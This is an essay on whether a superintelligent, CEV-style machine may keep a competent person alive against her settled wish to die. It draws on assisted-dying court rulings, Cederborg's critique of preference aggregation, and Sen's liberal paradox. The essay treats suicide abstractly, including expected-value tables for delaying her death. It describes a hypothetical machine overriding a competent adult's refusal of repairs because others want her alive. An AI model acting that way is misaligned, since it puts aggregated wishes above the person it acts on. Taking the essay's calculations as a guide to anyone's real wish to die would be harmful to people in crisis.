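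The view that Mara's worth isn't hers to trade also fits badly with a ban that rests on a collective will. If the machine keeps her alive to spare Ben's grief, or because billions of people would be happier if nobody died, it is using her life for their benefit, and people who hold this view can hardly let others trade her worth either.

The German court rejected a related argument, that a person who takes her own life gives up her dignity because she destroys the basis of her self-determination. The judges answered that human dignity is the reason for respecting a person's self-determination and doesn't limit it. On their account, she is treated as a person only if she can shape her life by her own standards. A machine that enforced Velleman's view would choose between these two ideas of dignity for Mara.

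### Another year's delay

The remaining reason for refusing Mara is that she might change her mind. In case 2, reflection won't change it, but a new experience might, such as falling in love with someone she hasn't met yet. Her yearly chance of recovering the will to live probably falls over time, because a wish that has survived many years of new experiences is less likely to disappear in the next year. If the chance stayed constant, it could justify endless delay.

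Suppose that recovering the will to live would be 1,000 times as good for Mara as a year of unwanted life is bad. Another year's delay is then worthwhile if her chance of recovering in that year is above 0.1%. If the chance starts at 5% and halves every year, delay is worthwhile for six years. The chance is about 0.16% in the sixth year and 0.08% in the seventh.

| Year of delay | Chance of recovery that year | Expected gain | Cost |
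|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 25 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 12.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.625% | 6.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.313% | 3.1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.156% | 1.6 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.078% | 0.8 | 1 |

The calculation justifies making Mara wait six years, but no longer. By then, about 9.5% of people in her position would have recovered. If the machine held the others forever, only about one in 640 of them would recover.

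This is a good argument for delay, but it is much stronger for someone in crisis today. Experts told the German court that 80% to 90% of people who survive an unpremeditated suicide attempt later regard the decision as a mistake. When recovery is that likely, the case for protecting and helping the person is overwhelming. Mara has already wanted to die for decades, so her chance of recovery may be well below 5% even before the machine makes her wait.

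The value of 1,000 is an assumption, and someone who expects a recovered Mara to live for a million happy years will think it far too low. But because the chance halves every year, making the value a thousand times larger adds only about ten years to the delay. The delay lasts 16 years if recovery is worth a million, and 26 years if it is worth a billion.

The delay becomes permanent if the value of future life has no upper limit, because any chance of recovery, however small, then outweighs the harm of living another year. It is tempting to assume there is no limit in a world without ageing, where a life has no fixed end and good years can keep adding up.

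However, the unwanted years can keep adding up too. About 90% of people in Mara's position never recover, and a permanent ban would force them to live on indefinitely. If the possible gain is infinite, so is the possible loss, and subtracting one from the other gives no answer. The argument for delay seems to give an answer only because it includes the whole of a happy future but only one year of an unwanted future at a time.

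The assumption would also rule out much more than a chosen death. Anna could never climb a mountain, since even a tiny risk of a fatal fall would threaten an infinitely valuable future. A patient in unbearable pain would have to endure it as long as there was any chance of a cure. Hardly anyone accepts these conclusions, which suggests that people don't think more life outweighs everything else.

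An endless life also doesn't have to be infinitely valuable to the person living it. Suppose that Mara's first thousand years after recovering are worth 1,000 to her, and each further thousand is worth half as much as the one before. Her future is then worth at most 2,000, however long it lasts, and the delay is justified for seven years instead of six. Nobody knows whether the value of a long life falls like this. But the defender can't assume that it doesn't, especially when the person who has lived for 400 years says that it has.

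### What courts let a majority decide

Several courts have considered how far a majority may restrict a person's decision to die, though none has ruled on a machine that prevents death. One case arose from a law that Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, passed in November 2015. The law made assisting suicide as a professionalised service punishable by up to three years in prison. Seriously ill people, associations that offered such help, doctors and lawyers challenged it.

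In 2020 the Bundesverfassungsgericht declared the 2015 law on assisted suicide void. It held that the constitution protects a right to a self-determined death at every stage of life, whether or not the person is ill, and that the person doesn't have to justify the decision. Lawmakers may make sure that the decision is free, informed and lasting, and they may act against social pressure. But they may not prohibit assistance merely because it conflicts with majority opinion or to keep the number of deaths down. The 2015 law placed every decision to die under "an irrefutable blanket suspicion of lacking freedom and reflection". The judges found it disproportionate because it left people who had decided freely with no real chance of finding help.

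That reasoning protects Mara almost completely. Her good health doesn't count against her, and disapproval doesn't justify a ban, however many people share it. The court allowed the state to protect other people, for instance by trying to prevent imitation, but not by effectively abolishing the individual's right.

The European Court of Human Rights gives majorities more discretion. In *Haas v. Switzerland*, a man with a mental illness wanted the state to help him die without pain or risk. Buyse (2011), in *States Not Obliged to Assist Persons Wishing to Commit Suicide*, reports that the man had approached around 170 psychiatrists and that none would give him the prescription he needed. The ruling, *Case of Haas v. Switzerland* (2011), stated that a person who can freely decide when and how her life will end has a right to make that decision, as part of her private life, but found that Switzerland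 had not violated this right. According to the German court's account of the judgment, states must prevent a suicide if the person hasn't decided freely and with full understanding.

Dániel Karsai, a Hungarian human rights lawyer with a form of motor neurone disease that has no known cure, wanted to decide when and how to die before the illness became intolerable to him. *Judgment concerning Hungary*, a notice from the European Court of Human Rights, explains that anyone who helped him would have risked prosecution in Hungary, even if he had died in a country that allowed assisted dying. The court ruled against him by six votes to one. The Law Society of Ireland's *No right to assisted dying ruling by ECtHR* (2024) says the court's main concerns were the possible effects on society and the risks of error and abuse.

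In *Case of Dániel Karsai v. Hungary*, the court also counted against Karsai the fact that most European states still prohibit assisted dying, despite a trend towards allowing it. It left Hungary considerable freedom to decide. Martin (2024) explains that the court had held in an earlier Belgian case that allowing assisted dying does not in itself violate the right to life. Under these two rulings, a state may permit assisted dying but doesn't have to.

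The judges in Strasbourg were deciding how much an international court should leave to national parliaments. Disagreement between countries is a good reason to leave them a lot, though *Right to Self-determined Death, European Court, and European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) suggests that critics could see this as an abdication of the court's duty to protect rights uniformly. A defender of the ban could use the judges' reasoning to support letting the collective decide, but that reasoning depends on there being many countries with different laws. CEV could produce one rule for the whole world, and Mara would then have nowhere else to go. Even where help was available abroad, the German court didn't let the state rely on it, because a state has to protect people's rights at home.

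The court's worries about error and abuse would also matter less in case 2, where the machine has established that Mara's wish is settled. The possible effects on society would remain, and they are close to what Velleman feared for people like Anna.

### Not being stopped and being helped

Haas and Karsai both needed help from other people. Haas wanted the state to provide it, and Karsai wanted the state not to punish anyone who did. Neither was asking the state to stop treating his body against his will.

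According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Karsai v Hungary* (2024), Karsai argued that Hungarian law was unfair because it let some terminally ill people hasten their deaths by refusing life-sustaining treatment, but denied others the medical help they would need to do so. The court found no discrimination. A patient who refuses treatment asks others to leave her body alone, but one who wants help dying asks them to act, and they may have good reasons not to.

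The German court protected the right to seek help with suicide as well as the right to refuse treatment, and it held that the state may not make it practically impossible for a willing helper to give that help. But the judges also said that "No one can ever be obliged to assist in another person's suicide." Mill similarly argued that people must be free to advise whatever others are free to do, though he was less sure about advisers who profit from their advice. Velleman, who thinks it wrong to help someone act wrongly, would give willing helpers less freedom.

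Mara might not need help to die. If the machine keeps her young by repairing her body every day, she can ask it to stop, which is much closer to refusing treatment than to what Haas or Karsai wanted. People who think she is making a terrible mistake would only have to let the repairs stop, without taking part in her death.

But suppose a single treatment she accepted at thirty had permanently freed her from ageing. She would have no repairs to refuse, and she might need someone's help to die. Her neighbours could decline to help, and they could fairly say they didn't want a machine to do it in their name either. But if another person were willing to help her, the machine would be stopping her by intervening.

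If the machine makes death impossible, it can't avoid responsibility by saying that it merely declines to help. A man who locks a visitor in his house can't claim that he is only declining to open the door. The German court applied a similar principle to the state, which may forbid dangerous forms of assistance only if some real way of carrying out a free decision remains. In Mara's world, the machine may control every such way. If it does, the people who direct it owe her more than they would owe a stranger who asked for their help, because they have taken away her ability to die without their help.

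## Leaving out other people's preferences about her life

Other people's wishes can keep Mara alive only if the machine adopts them. Its designers could therefore protect her earlier, by not counting some of the preferences about her. Thomas Cederborg, who writes about goals for superintelligent machines on the forum LessWrong, proposed a filter of this kind in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). He was worried about people who want others to suffer and wasn't thinking of people who want to die.

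### How a few fanatics could win

Cederborg criticizes the version of CEV that uses Bostrom's parliament, in which delegates bargain as if a lottery among the votes would decide the outcome. He assumes that the machine has extrapolated everyone perfectly and that each person has a faithful delegate, so any remaining fault must lie in the bargaining. The delegates vote only once, to choose which machine should succeed the present one.

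A small minority, the fanatics, believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible. They aren't bluffing to get a better deal. If nobody makes them an offer, their delegates will vote for the worst punishment the machine could devise, and the heretics' delegates have to treat those votes as a real chance of that outcome. The fanatics would give up a small chance of the worst punishment for near certainty of a lesser one. The heretics dread the worst punishment so much that they would accept the same trade. Nearly everyone, including the heretics, then votes for the lesser punishment.

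In his 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts this argument and illustrates it with figures. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven scores 1, an empty future 0 and hell −100, then without a deal the other 99% face a lottery worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than an empty future. They would do better to hand over the entire future in return for not being hurt.

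If hell were 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery would be worth about −9, and the majority would accept a terrible future instead. There is no limit to how bad the lesser punishment can be, as long as the machine can find a far worse one.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start the bargaining from a lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

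The same fault appears on a smaller scale. In the comments on his 2023 post, Cederborg describes a man who wants everyone else punished but would settle for extra influence over distant galaxies, and who gets more influence the more hateful he is. Cederborg also compares two animal rights activists. Todd opposes all suffering, while Jeff wants people who eat meat to be punished for it, and the parliament would give one Jeff more power than a large number of Todds. This is a problem for Arbital's use of animal protection as an example of how well the parliament treats a caring minority.

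One commenter replied that true fanatics are rare, and that probably nobody would still want eternal torture for others after full reflection. Cederborg answered that the people most determined to hurt others will have the advantage in any population the machine starts from. He is right about the direction of the effect, but its size depends on how many fanatics there are and how bad hell can be compared with how good heaven can be. A single fanatic among 8 billion people could control the whole future only if hell were about 8 billion times as bad as heaven is good, and nobody knows whether it could be.

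The flaw could affect Mara even though Ben is not a fanatic. Someone who thought wanting to die was a sin, and that Mara deserved to live in misery for it, would have more bargaining power over her than Ben, who would only miss her.

Another commenter suggested that the machine should never put anyone in a situation they don't consent to, and should always allow suicide. That would give Mara what she wants, but Cederborg pointed out that it wouldn't stop the fanatics, because the machine could carry out their punishment after the heretics had died. In his original example, the machine hurts each heretic by creating and tormenting other minds the heretic cares about. Freedom to die is also a poor defence against cruelty, since nobody should have to die to escape it.

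### Who decides which preferences about her count

Cederborg thinks the lottery is only part of the problem. He imagines Steve, an ordinary person among billions. A machine that follows the group will adopt preferences about Steve, who has no meaningful influence over which ones it adopts. Dropping the lottery doesn't give him that influence, because a bare majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

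*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, January 2025) argues that other ways of combining wishes have the same fault. One method picks the option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote (the Condorcet criterion). Suppose that 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice to hurt the other 49%. A machine using this method would hurt the 49%, however strongly they objected. In ordinary politics, a majority wouldn't risk a civil war for something it barely cared about, but a superintelligence could remove that risk.

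Another method scores every option for each person, rescales each person's scores to have the same variance (a measure of spread), and adds them up. Cederborg shows that this gives control to a person who values one option and regards all the others as equally worthless. With n options, his favourite scores about √n after rescaling. For someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half, the gap between a good option and a bad one is only 2. With more than about 3 × 10²⁰ options, he would therefore outvote 8 billion such people, and there could easily be that many possible designs for a successor machine.

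A proposed repair keeps the lottery but lets the delegates vote only for changes that make nobody worse off. Cederborg objects that with billions of people, no such change exists, because at least one of them will think a machine that lets heretics go unpunished is worse than no machine at all. A commenter put the chance of this at only 20%.

For Mara, much would depend on what "worse off" is measured against. Compared with a world without the machine, where she would eventually have died, a ban on dying makes her worse off, so the delegates couldn't vote for it. But if the machine is already keeping everyone alive, letting her die makes Ben worse off, so they couldn't vote for that either.

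Cederborg's example of Dave comes closest to Mara's situation. Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to remain the kind of person who likes doing so. Everyone else wants him to stop being that kind of person, and the machine could change him without side effects. Cederborg stipulates that everyone feels equally strongly and that nobody cares about autonomy as such. A machine that does what the group wants will change Dave, while one that gives him a meaningful say over preferences about him will leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no version of CEV can include this safeguard, which he considers necessary for individuals but far from sufficient.

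The example proves that the two designs can conflict, but not that they would in Mara's case. Real people do care about autonomy and might leave her alone for that reason, although this would still depend on how much they cared.

Cederborg also claims that Steve has no reason to expect the machine to want to help him rather than hurt him, which seems too strong. If Yudkowsky is right that people's hatreds cancel out and their kindness adds up, Steve has some reason for hope. Mara has less, because people would keep her alive mostly out of kindness.

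Cederborg makes another point that is more important for legitimacy. He argues that until someone chooses a method for combining people's wishes, humanity has no single will that the method could get right or wrong. Different methods produce different wills from the same people. If a defender of the ban tells Mara that humanity wants her to live, she can ask whether that would still be true if the programmers had chosen another reasonable method. The defender has a good answer only if people agree so widely that every reasonable method gives the same result.

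### Cederborg's rule

Cederborg's solution is to count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of the machine taking it into account. The same rule would apply to everyone. Cederborg presents this rule as a starting point for many possible designs.

Under this rule, the fanatics' delegates have nothing to threaten anyone with. Wanting someone to suffer as much as possible isn't concern for his well-being in any ordinary sense, and no heretic would approve of the machine counting such a wish.

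Cederborg did not test his rule on someone who wants to die, so its application to Mara is an inference from its wording. In case 2, it would exclude a neighbour who wanted her kept alive out of spite. It would also exclude a stranger who thinks that every death makes the world poorer, because his concern is for the world. Ben's fear of being lonely wouldn't count either, because it is concern for Ben. But Ben also believes that Mara has good centuries ahead of her, and he wants her to have them for her own sake. That wish counts whether or not she approves, because it expresses concern for her well-being.

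So the rule excludes what Ben wants out of grief but not what he wants out of kindness, and wishes made out of kindness may be enough to keep Mara alive. Suppose 6 billion people want her to live, and only one in ten wants it for her sake. The rule excludes 5.4 billion wishes and leaves 600 million against her wish to die.

People who want a ban as protection against their own fatal mistakes could have one that exempted Mara. If they insist that the ban cover everyone, part of what they want is about her, and that part should have to pass the same test as Ben's wish.

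Arbital describes a filter with a similar gap. Yudkowsky suggested that if CEV produced something its builders found too horrible to allow, they could run it again without the parts of people's wills that would act with no concern for others if given unchecked power. This would remove the fanatics but leave Ben's wish to keep Mara alive, because he would care about her however much power he had.

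Cederborg's wording also doesn't specify whose idea of well-being the machine should use. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that suffering will save a heretic's soul. If the machine judged his wish by his own beliefs, he would count as benevolent, and the threats could begin again. The designers need another standard, and the obvious candidate is the idea of well-being held by the person the wish is about.

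### Repairing the rule

Suppose a wish counts as concern for Mara only if it would promote her well-being as she would understand it on full reflection. The machine might still count Ben's wish in case 2. Mara would presumably judge that more life wouldn't be good for her, which seems to exclude his wish, but she may admit that she would enjoy another century and still think her life has reached its proper end. Ben's wish would then promote her well-being by her own standard.

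The designers could close this gap by defining Mara's well-being as whatever she would want overall. But then nobody could show concern for her by wanting something she wouldn't want, and the condition about well-being would add very little to the condition about approval.

In case 1, judging Mara's well-being by her extrapolated standard helps the defender of compulsory survival. A better-informed Mara would want to live, so billions of people's wishes that she live would count as concern for her even while she objected to them. The fact that she would want to live if she knew more is a good reason to tell her what she doesn't know, but the machine could also use other people's wishes to keep her alive after she had listened and disagreed.

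In case 3, Mara has no settled standard, so the designers have to decide what to do with wishes that neither pass nor fail. If the machine counts them, her neighbours gain power over her because she is uncertain. If it leaves them out, she can act on her actual wish and may die, although she might have come to want to live.

A stricter repair would drop the condition about well-being and require Mara's approval for every preference about her. Ben's kindness could then no longer keep her alive in case 2. In case 1, the result depends on whether the current Mara or the better-informed Mara has to approve. The better-informed Mara might welcome Ben's wish, so requiring her approval might change nothing. The current Mara could refuse to let the machine count even Ben's wish that someone tell her that her friend is alive.

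However, a filter that excludes other people's preferences would still leave the machine with Mara's own extrapolated wish to live. The defender would have to rely on that wish alone, and it supports interrupting her but not holding her indefinitely. In case 3, an extrapolated Mara's approval would be as unsettled as her wish, so only her actual approval could give an answer.

The stricter rule would seriously harm other people. Someone in a present-day suicidal crisis may refuse all help when she needs it most, and her family's wish to keep her safe should still count. An infant can't approve of anyone's wish that he be fed. A bystander's wish that Mara not attack Ben is also a preference about Mara, and she shouldn't be able to veto it. Cederborg asks only for meaningful influence, which need not be a veto, and he admits that it will often be unclear whether a design provides it.

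The designers could instead keep Cederborg's rule for most purposes and require Mara's approval only for irreversible outcomes. If the machine applied this requirement one day at a time, it would protect her against the wrong thing. Because death is irreversible and another day of life isn't, other people would need her approval to have her killed but not to keep her alive until tomorrow, and they could repeat that decision every day.

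It works better if the designers apply it to the whole policy. A ban that Mara can never lift is irreversible for her, so it would need her approval. In case 1, other people's concern could then justify stopping her until she had heard about her friend, but not stopping her permanently. Case 3 would allow a longer delay, after which the decision would be hers.

This version gives up less than requiring her approval for everything, because it allows emergency help and ordinary kindness. It still lets Mara die by mistake in case 1 if she hears the truth and doesn't believe it. It also requires someone to judge when a delay has become permanent, and they can't work that out from the fact that death is irreversible.

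### Malicious preferences and all external preferences

Philosophers argued about which preferences to count long before anyone proposed CEV. The economist John Harsanyi defended a form of utilitarianism on which society should satisfy people's preferences as far as it can. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians help other people satisfy their preferences because they feel goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't require anyone to help him hurt another.

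Harsanyi's exception would exclude the fanatics' preferences but not Ben's wish that Mara live, which comes from goodwill. It would protect her even less than Cederborg's rule does, because Ben's loneliness and the stranger's regret at every death aren't malicious either and would also count against her.

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, went much further in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what a person will enjoy or have herself, from external preferences, about what other people will have. He thought counting external preferences, even kind ones, denies people equal treatment. In one of his examples, people who don't swim want their town to build a pool rather than a theatre because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wish, swimmers benefit from their admirers' preferences as well as their own, while theatregoers without admirers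 have only their own.

If the machine left out external preferences, Mara would face almost no opposition in case 2. Eight billion people could still want to go on living, but their wishes about her life would no longer count.

Dworkin's test would keep Ben's wish to go on having dinner with Mara, because that is a preference about what he will enjoy, but it would discard his selfless hope that she will flourish. Cederborg's condition about well-being would discard the wish and keep the hope. Dworkin's test is much better for Mara, because few people know her well enough to miss her, while billions of strangers can hope that she will flourish.

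The test would be much worse for anyone who depends on other people's concern. On Arbital's account, CEV extrapolates only living humans, so it protects animals only through the preferences of people who care about them, and the test would exclude those preferences. Parents' hopes for their children would count only to the extent that the parents expected to benefit. Few people would want to live under a machine that left out so much of what they care about.

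The designers could avoid most of these drawbacks by excluding only other people's preferences about whether a competent adult goes on living. Animals, children, and people whose judgment is impaired in a crisis would keep their protection. Mara would be free to die in case 2, and in case 1 only her own extrapolated wish could be used against her.

But neither Harsanyi's argument nor Dworkin's explains such a narrow exclusion. Harsanyi did not object to preferences that come from kindness, and Dworkin's worry about double counting applies as much to preferences about swimming pools as to preferences about someone's death. Designers who excluded only other people's preferences about Mara's life would already have decided that her life is hers to end.

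Dworkin did not expect a legislature to separate people's personal preferences from their external ones when it counted votes, so he thought people needed rights against decisions that external preferences were likely to determine. A superintelligence might be able to separate the two kinds of preference, but its designers would still need a reason to let Mara decide about her own death regardless of what other people want.

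## A protected personal sphere and Sen's liberal paradox

One reason to let Mara decide would be that her death belongs to her personal sphere, the choices that a person alone is entitled to make, whatever others prefer. Mill described a circle around every human being that no government should overstep. If Mara's death falls inside her circle, the machine doesn't have to sort her neighbours' wishes into kind and selfish ones, because neither kind can decide the matter.

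People often complain that majority rule lets the many control one person's private life. The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that protecting personal spheres can conflict even with a wish that everyone shares.

### The theorem

Sen looked for a rule that takes everyone's ranking of the possible outcomes and makes a choice for the whole society. He set three conditions:

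- The rule must work for any set of rankings that people might have.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule must never choose the less popular one while the other is available. Economists call this the Pareto principle.
- At least two people must each settle one personal matter. For each of them there is a pair of outcomes such that, if she prefers one of the pair, the rule never chooses the other while her favourite is available.

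No rule can meet all three. An invented elderly couple, Ann and Ben (not Mara's friend Ben), shows why. Both are seriously ill, and they live in a country that would allow one of them, but not both, an assisted death. Ann most wants Ben's suffering to end, because he is more ill, and failing that, her own. Ben wants them both to live, but if one of them has to die, he would rather it were him, because he can't bear to lose her. A real couple in this position would need care and protection from pressure, but this example is only about the logic of their rankings.

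| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ben dies | Ann dies | Neither dies |
| Ben | Neither dies | Ben dies | Ann dies |

Ann has the right to decide between her own death and neither of them dying, and she prefers her own death. Ben has the same right over his own life, and he prefers that neither die. Both prefer Ben's death to Ann's. Together these rankings form a cycle, so any choice breaks a condition. Choosing that neither die overrides Ann's right, choosing Ben's death overrides his, and choosing Ann's death rejects an outcome they both prefer.

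Sen's own example has the same structure. A prude would rather read *Lady Chatterley's Lover* himself than let a less prudish man enjoy it, and the other man would most like the prude to read it. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on combining preferences for AI systems, calls such preferences "nosy" and includes among its examples the wish to protect people from choices that might harm them. Unlike the two men's preferences, which come from disapproval and mischief, Ann's and Ben's come from love, so removing malice from people's wishes would not remove the conflict.

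### How far the theorem reaches

A machine could protect Mara without contradicting the theorem. If she were the only person with a protected choice, the machine could satisfy both conditions by adopting her ranking of everything, which would be absurd but consistent. In case 2, the wish that she live also isn't unanimous, because she dissents. The difficulty arises when everyone has the same protection, as a fair system would presumably require.

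CEV would face Sen's paradox too. The machine acts on coherent wishes, and coherence requires less than unanimity, so it would presumably act on a strong wish that everyone shared. It can't do that in every case and also always let each person decide whether she dies. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the conflict, because leaving both Ann and Ben alive is one of the three outcomes, and it overrides Ann.

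Extrapolation might help by narrowing the range of rankings the machine has to handle. If reflection removed every wish about other people's lives, the cycle could never form. But that would require Ann to stop caring how much Ben suffers, and it is hard to see why knowing more would make her stop. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a version of the paradox in the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and argues that ruling out the preferences that cause it does not easily resolve it there either.

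### Giving up a right

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed that a person waives a right if exercising it would lead, through a series of other people's rights and unanimous preferences, to an outcome she likes no better than the one she was trying to avoid. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, agrees that this version of rights is consistent with Sen's other conditions.

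Ben wants to use his right to prevent his own death, so that neither of them dies. Ann would then use her right to choose her own death. Ben likes that outcome even less than dying himself, so under Gibbard's rule he counts as having waived his right. Ann has no reason to waive hers, because the outcome where neither dies is already her last choice. Without Ben's right, the cycle disappears, and the outcome under the rule is that Ben dies.

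So the rule ends the life of the one person who wanted them both to live. Ben might make that sacrifice himself, though anyone who cared about him should ask whether he was under pressure. But that is very different from a machine working out that he would make it and proceeding without asking him. Enoch's objection to hypothetical consent applies fully here. A waiver of the right to stay alive should count only if the person actually makes it.

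Using her right to die could also lead to something Mara would hate more than living on. If she had founded a village, for example, its members might each use their own right to leave once she was gone. Gibbard's rule would then treat her as having waived her right, and the machine would keep her alive. It would be better for the machine to tell her what would happen to the village and let her decide.

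The rule also has technical problems. It assumes that each person looks ahead to what others will do, but that the others don't look ahead. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, examined later attempts to repair the rule and found that the difficulties were worse than their proposers had thought. With three or more people, even a modest version of the repaired rule can reject every available outcome, which makes it a poor basis for a system covering 8 billion people.

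### Giving up a preference

Sen preferred to limit what agreement could do. He distinguished a person's preferences from the preferences she wants society to count. He called someone "liberal" if she wants society to count only those of her preferences that fit with what everyone wants within their own spheres. Suzumura's version of Sen's proof shows that one such person is enough to remove the conflict.

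Together, Ann's and Ben's choices about their own lives rank Ann's death first, no death second and Ben's death last. If Ann is liberal, she withdraws her preference for Ben's death over her own because it conflicts with that ranking. The couple then no longer share that preference, and Ann's death is the only outcome without an objection. The result is the same if Ben is liberal instead. Gibbard's rule and Sen's both restore consistency, but they differ on who dies.

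CEV already contains something like Sen's distinction, since a desire enters a person's extrapolation only if she would want it to. A neighbour might hope that Mara lives and, on reflection, not want his hope to count against her. One such neighbour would be enough to block the Pareto principle, which requires unanimity, but he would make little difference to CEV, because coherence can survive a great deal of dissent. Mara would need a large number of liberal neighbours.

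### Rights that come before the ranking

Robert Nozick thought Sen was wrong to build rights into the social ranking. In Nozick's view, people exercise their rights first, and this fixes some features of the world, such as whether he lives in Massachusetts or New York. Society can then rank the options that remain, "if there are any choices left to make!"

For the couple, this means that Ann and Ben each decide whether to die, so Ann dies and Ben lives. Their shared preference for Ben's death has no effect because the options it compares are no longer both available.

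With a protected personal sphere, Mara would decide before the machine combines anyone's wishes. If she chose to die, the collective will could rank only futures in which she dies. It could still decide much else, such as how to support her friends or what happens to her work, but it could not keep her alive.

Nozick's approach requires that everyone be able to exercise their rights at the same time. The original example of Ann and Ben doesn't meet that requirement, because only one of them may have an assisted death, so their rights would have conflicted if both had wanted one. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) notes the same defect in Sen's example, where at most one of the two men can read the book. Mara's world may be better suited to Nozick's approach, since the machine can stop repairing one body without having to keep repairing another.

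### Rights as permitted moves

Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura developed a similar idea in a 1992 paper that Suzumura includes in his collection. They describe a right as a set of permitted moves in a game. The rules list the players, the moves open to each, and the outcome of each combination of moves. A person's right is her freedom to make any of her permitted moves, together with the duty of others to keep to theirs.

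In their main example, two people each own a white shirt and a blue one, and neither knows what the other will wear. One wants to match and the other wants to be different, so whichever colours they put on, one of them will wish he had chosen the other shirt. If each person has a right to get the outcome he prefers whenever only his shirt is at issue, somebody's right is always violated, even though both wore the shirt they chose. The three economists conclude that the right to choose a shirt doesn't guarantee a result one will like.

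On this account, Mara can either let the repairs continue or ask the machine to stop, and if she asks, it must stop. Her friends may argue with her, plead with her or refuse to be involved, but they may not have the repairs restarted.

Mara's power to choose matters because some rights protect people without giving them one. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura imagine a Hindu who wants the government to execute him for his religion so that he can become a martyr. The execution would still violate his right not to be persecuted. A right to life could likewise forbid everyone to kill Mara, even with her consent. Such a right wouldn't forbid her to refuse the repairs, but it would give her no way to end them. For that she needs what the philosophers call an active right, which lets her do something and obliges others to respect it.

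The game also affects case 1, in which a better-informed Mara would want to live. A move belongs to someone who can make it, and an extrapolated Mara can't make one. The three economists do allow an agent to act on a person's hypothetical choice, as with a Hindu's right to cremation, which he can't arrange once he is dead. Mara can still say what she wants, so there is much less reason to act on a prediction of what she would choose.

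Treating rights as permitted moves doesn't remove their conflict with unanimity. Suppose the country now allows both Ann and Ben an assisted death, and each regards losing both lives as the worst outcome. Whatever Ann decides, Ben prefers to live. Given that he will live, Ann prefers to die, so she does, although both would have preferred that Ben die and Ann live. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura believed that the problem persists under virtually every plausible concept of rights, and Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, worked out when it arises in games. Peter Hammond, in a paper summarised by the University of Warwick, likewise concluded that a society can respect all rights together only in exceptional cases.

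But the system now reaches an outcome without a cycle, and the only objection is that two people preferred a different outcome. To give them that outcome, someone would have to end Ben's life while he wanted to live. Their agreement doesn't justify that, because Ben didn't consent to die; he agreed only that his death would be less bad than Ann's.

### Three places for a constraint

The designers of a CEV could protect Mara's choice at three stages: in what the machine extrapolates, in how it combines the results, or in what the finished system may do.

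Leaving out preferences about Mara's life would work at the first stage. In the couple's case, it would remove the shared preference that causes the cycle. But the filter protects her only from the preferences it catches. A general wish for a simple world in which death is impossible might get through, and she would still be unable to die.

At the second stage, the machine would count everyone's wishes but let Mara's decide certain comparisons. Sen's condition gives her very little protection, because it covers a single pair of outcomes. Suppose she decides between two futures that are identical except that she dies in one. The machine could pick a third future, in which she lives and a street in Lisbon has one more lamp post, without violating her right. Gibbard considered a broader right, covering every pair of outcomes that differ only in a person's own sphere. That right would prevent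 the machine from getting around her choice by adding a lamp post, but it also causes the problem in the shirts example.

A constraint at the third stage would forbid the machine to repair the body of an adult who refuses, whatever the collective will favours. It is the most reliable of the three because it doesn't depend on why other people want that person alive or how the machine adds up their wishes, and because it is easier to check. Mara can tell whether the repairs have stopped, but she can't inspect eight billion extrapolated volitions.

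However, someone has to write the constraint that protects the personal sphere, which raises Yudkowsky's objection to programmers choosing rights. The constraint also has to bind every successor system, or humanity could remove it the first time the machine rewrote itself. Unless the designers added conditions, it would protect even a person's refusal of help in a crisis.

Some recent work on AI supports a constraint of this kind, though none of it concerns a wish to die. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against aligning a single powerful system with humanity's combined preferences. It proposes many systems, each following norms that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports that philosophers increasingly doubt that a machine follows people's values just by following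 their preferences. A machine that looks after bodies has a role much like a doctor's, and doctors generally accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment. But if the norm needs everyone's agreement, Mara could block a ban on dying, and her neighbours could block her exemption from it. Her protection therefore depends on somebody deciding what happens when people don't agree.

According to Reddy's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, Mishra uses Sen's theorem to argue that respecting the rights of many users inevitably conflicts with the Pareto principle, so developers should build separate AIs for separate people. "Inevitably" is too strong, since the theorem shows only that some sets of preferences produce a conflict. Separate AIs also wouldn't settle Mara's case, because hers would try to stop the repairs, her friend's would try to continue them, and somebody would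 still have to decide which AI may act on her body.

### Where the personal sphere ends

All of this assumes that Mara's death is a personal matter. Sen's definition compares complete descriptions of society that differ only in something personal, such as the colour of someone's bedroom walls. But in every future in which Mara dies, her friend also grieves, someone else looks after her garden, and people who would have met her never do. If her right covered only futures that differ only in whether she dies, it would never apply.

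Hardly any other right would apply either. *A Model for the Capability Approach* gives the example of a girl called Aditi who walks to a shop for ice cream while her mother worries about where she is. Even her trip isn't purely personal if "purely personal" means that nobody else feels anything about it.

A less literal definition would count a choice as personal when it leaves nobody else better or worse off. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) uses a similar condition, called Liberalism, which requires society to follow a person's ranking of options that are equally good for everyone else. This is a reasonable assumption for a theorem, but it would be cruel as a rule about dying. It would protect the choice to die only for people whom nobody would miss, so Mara would have less say the more people loved her.

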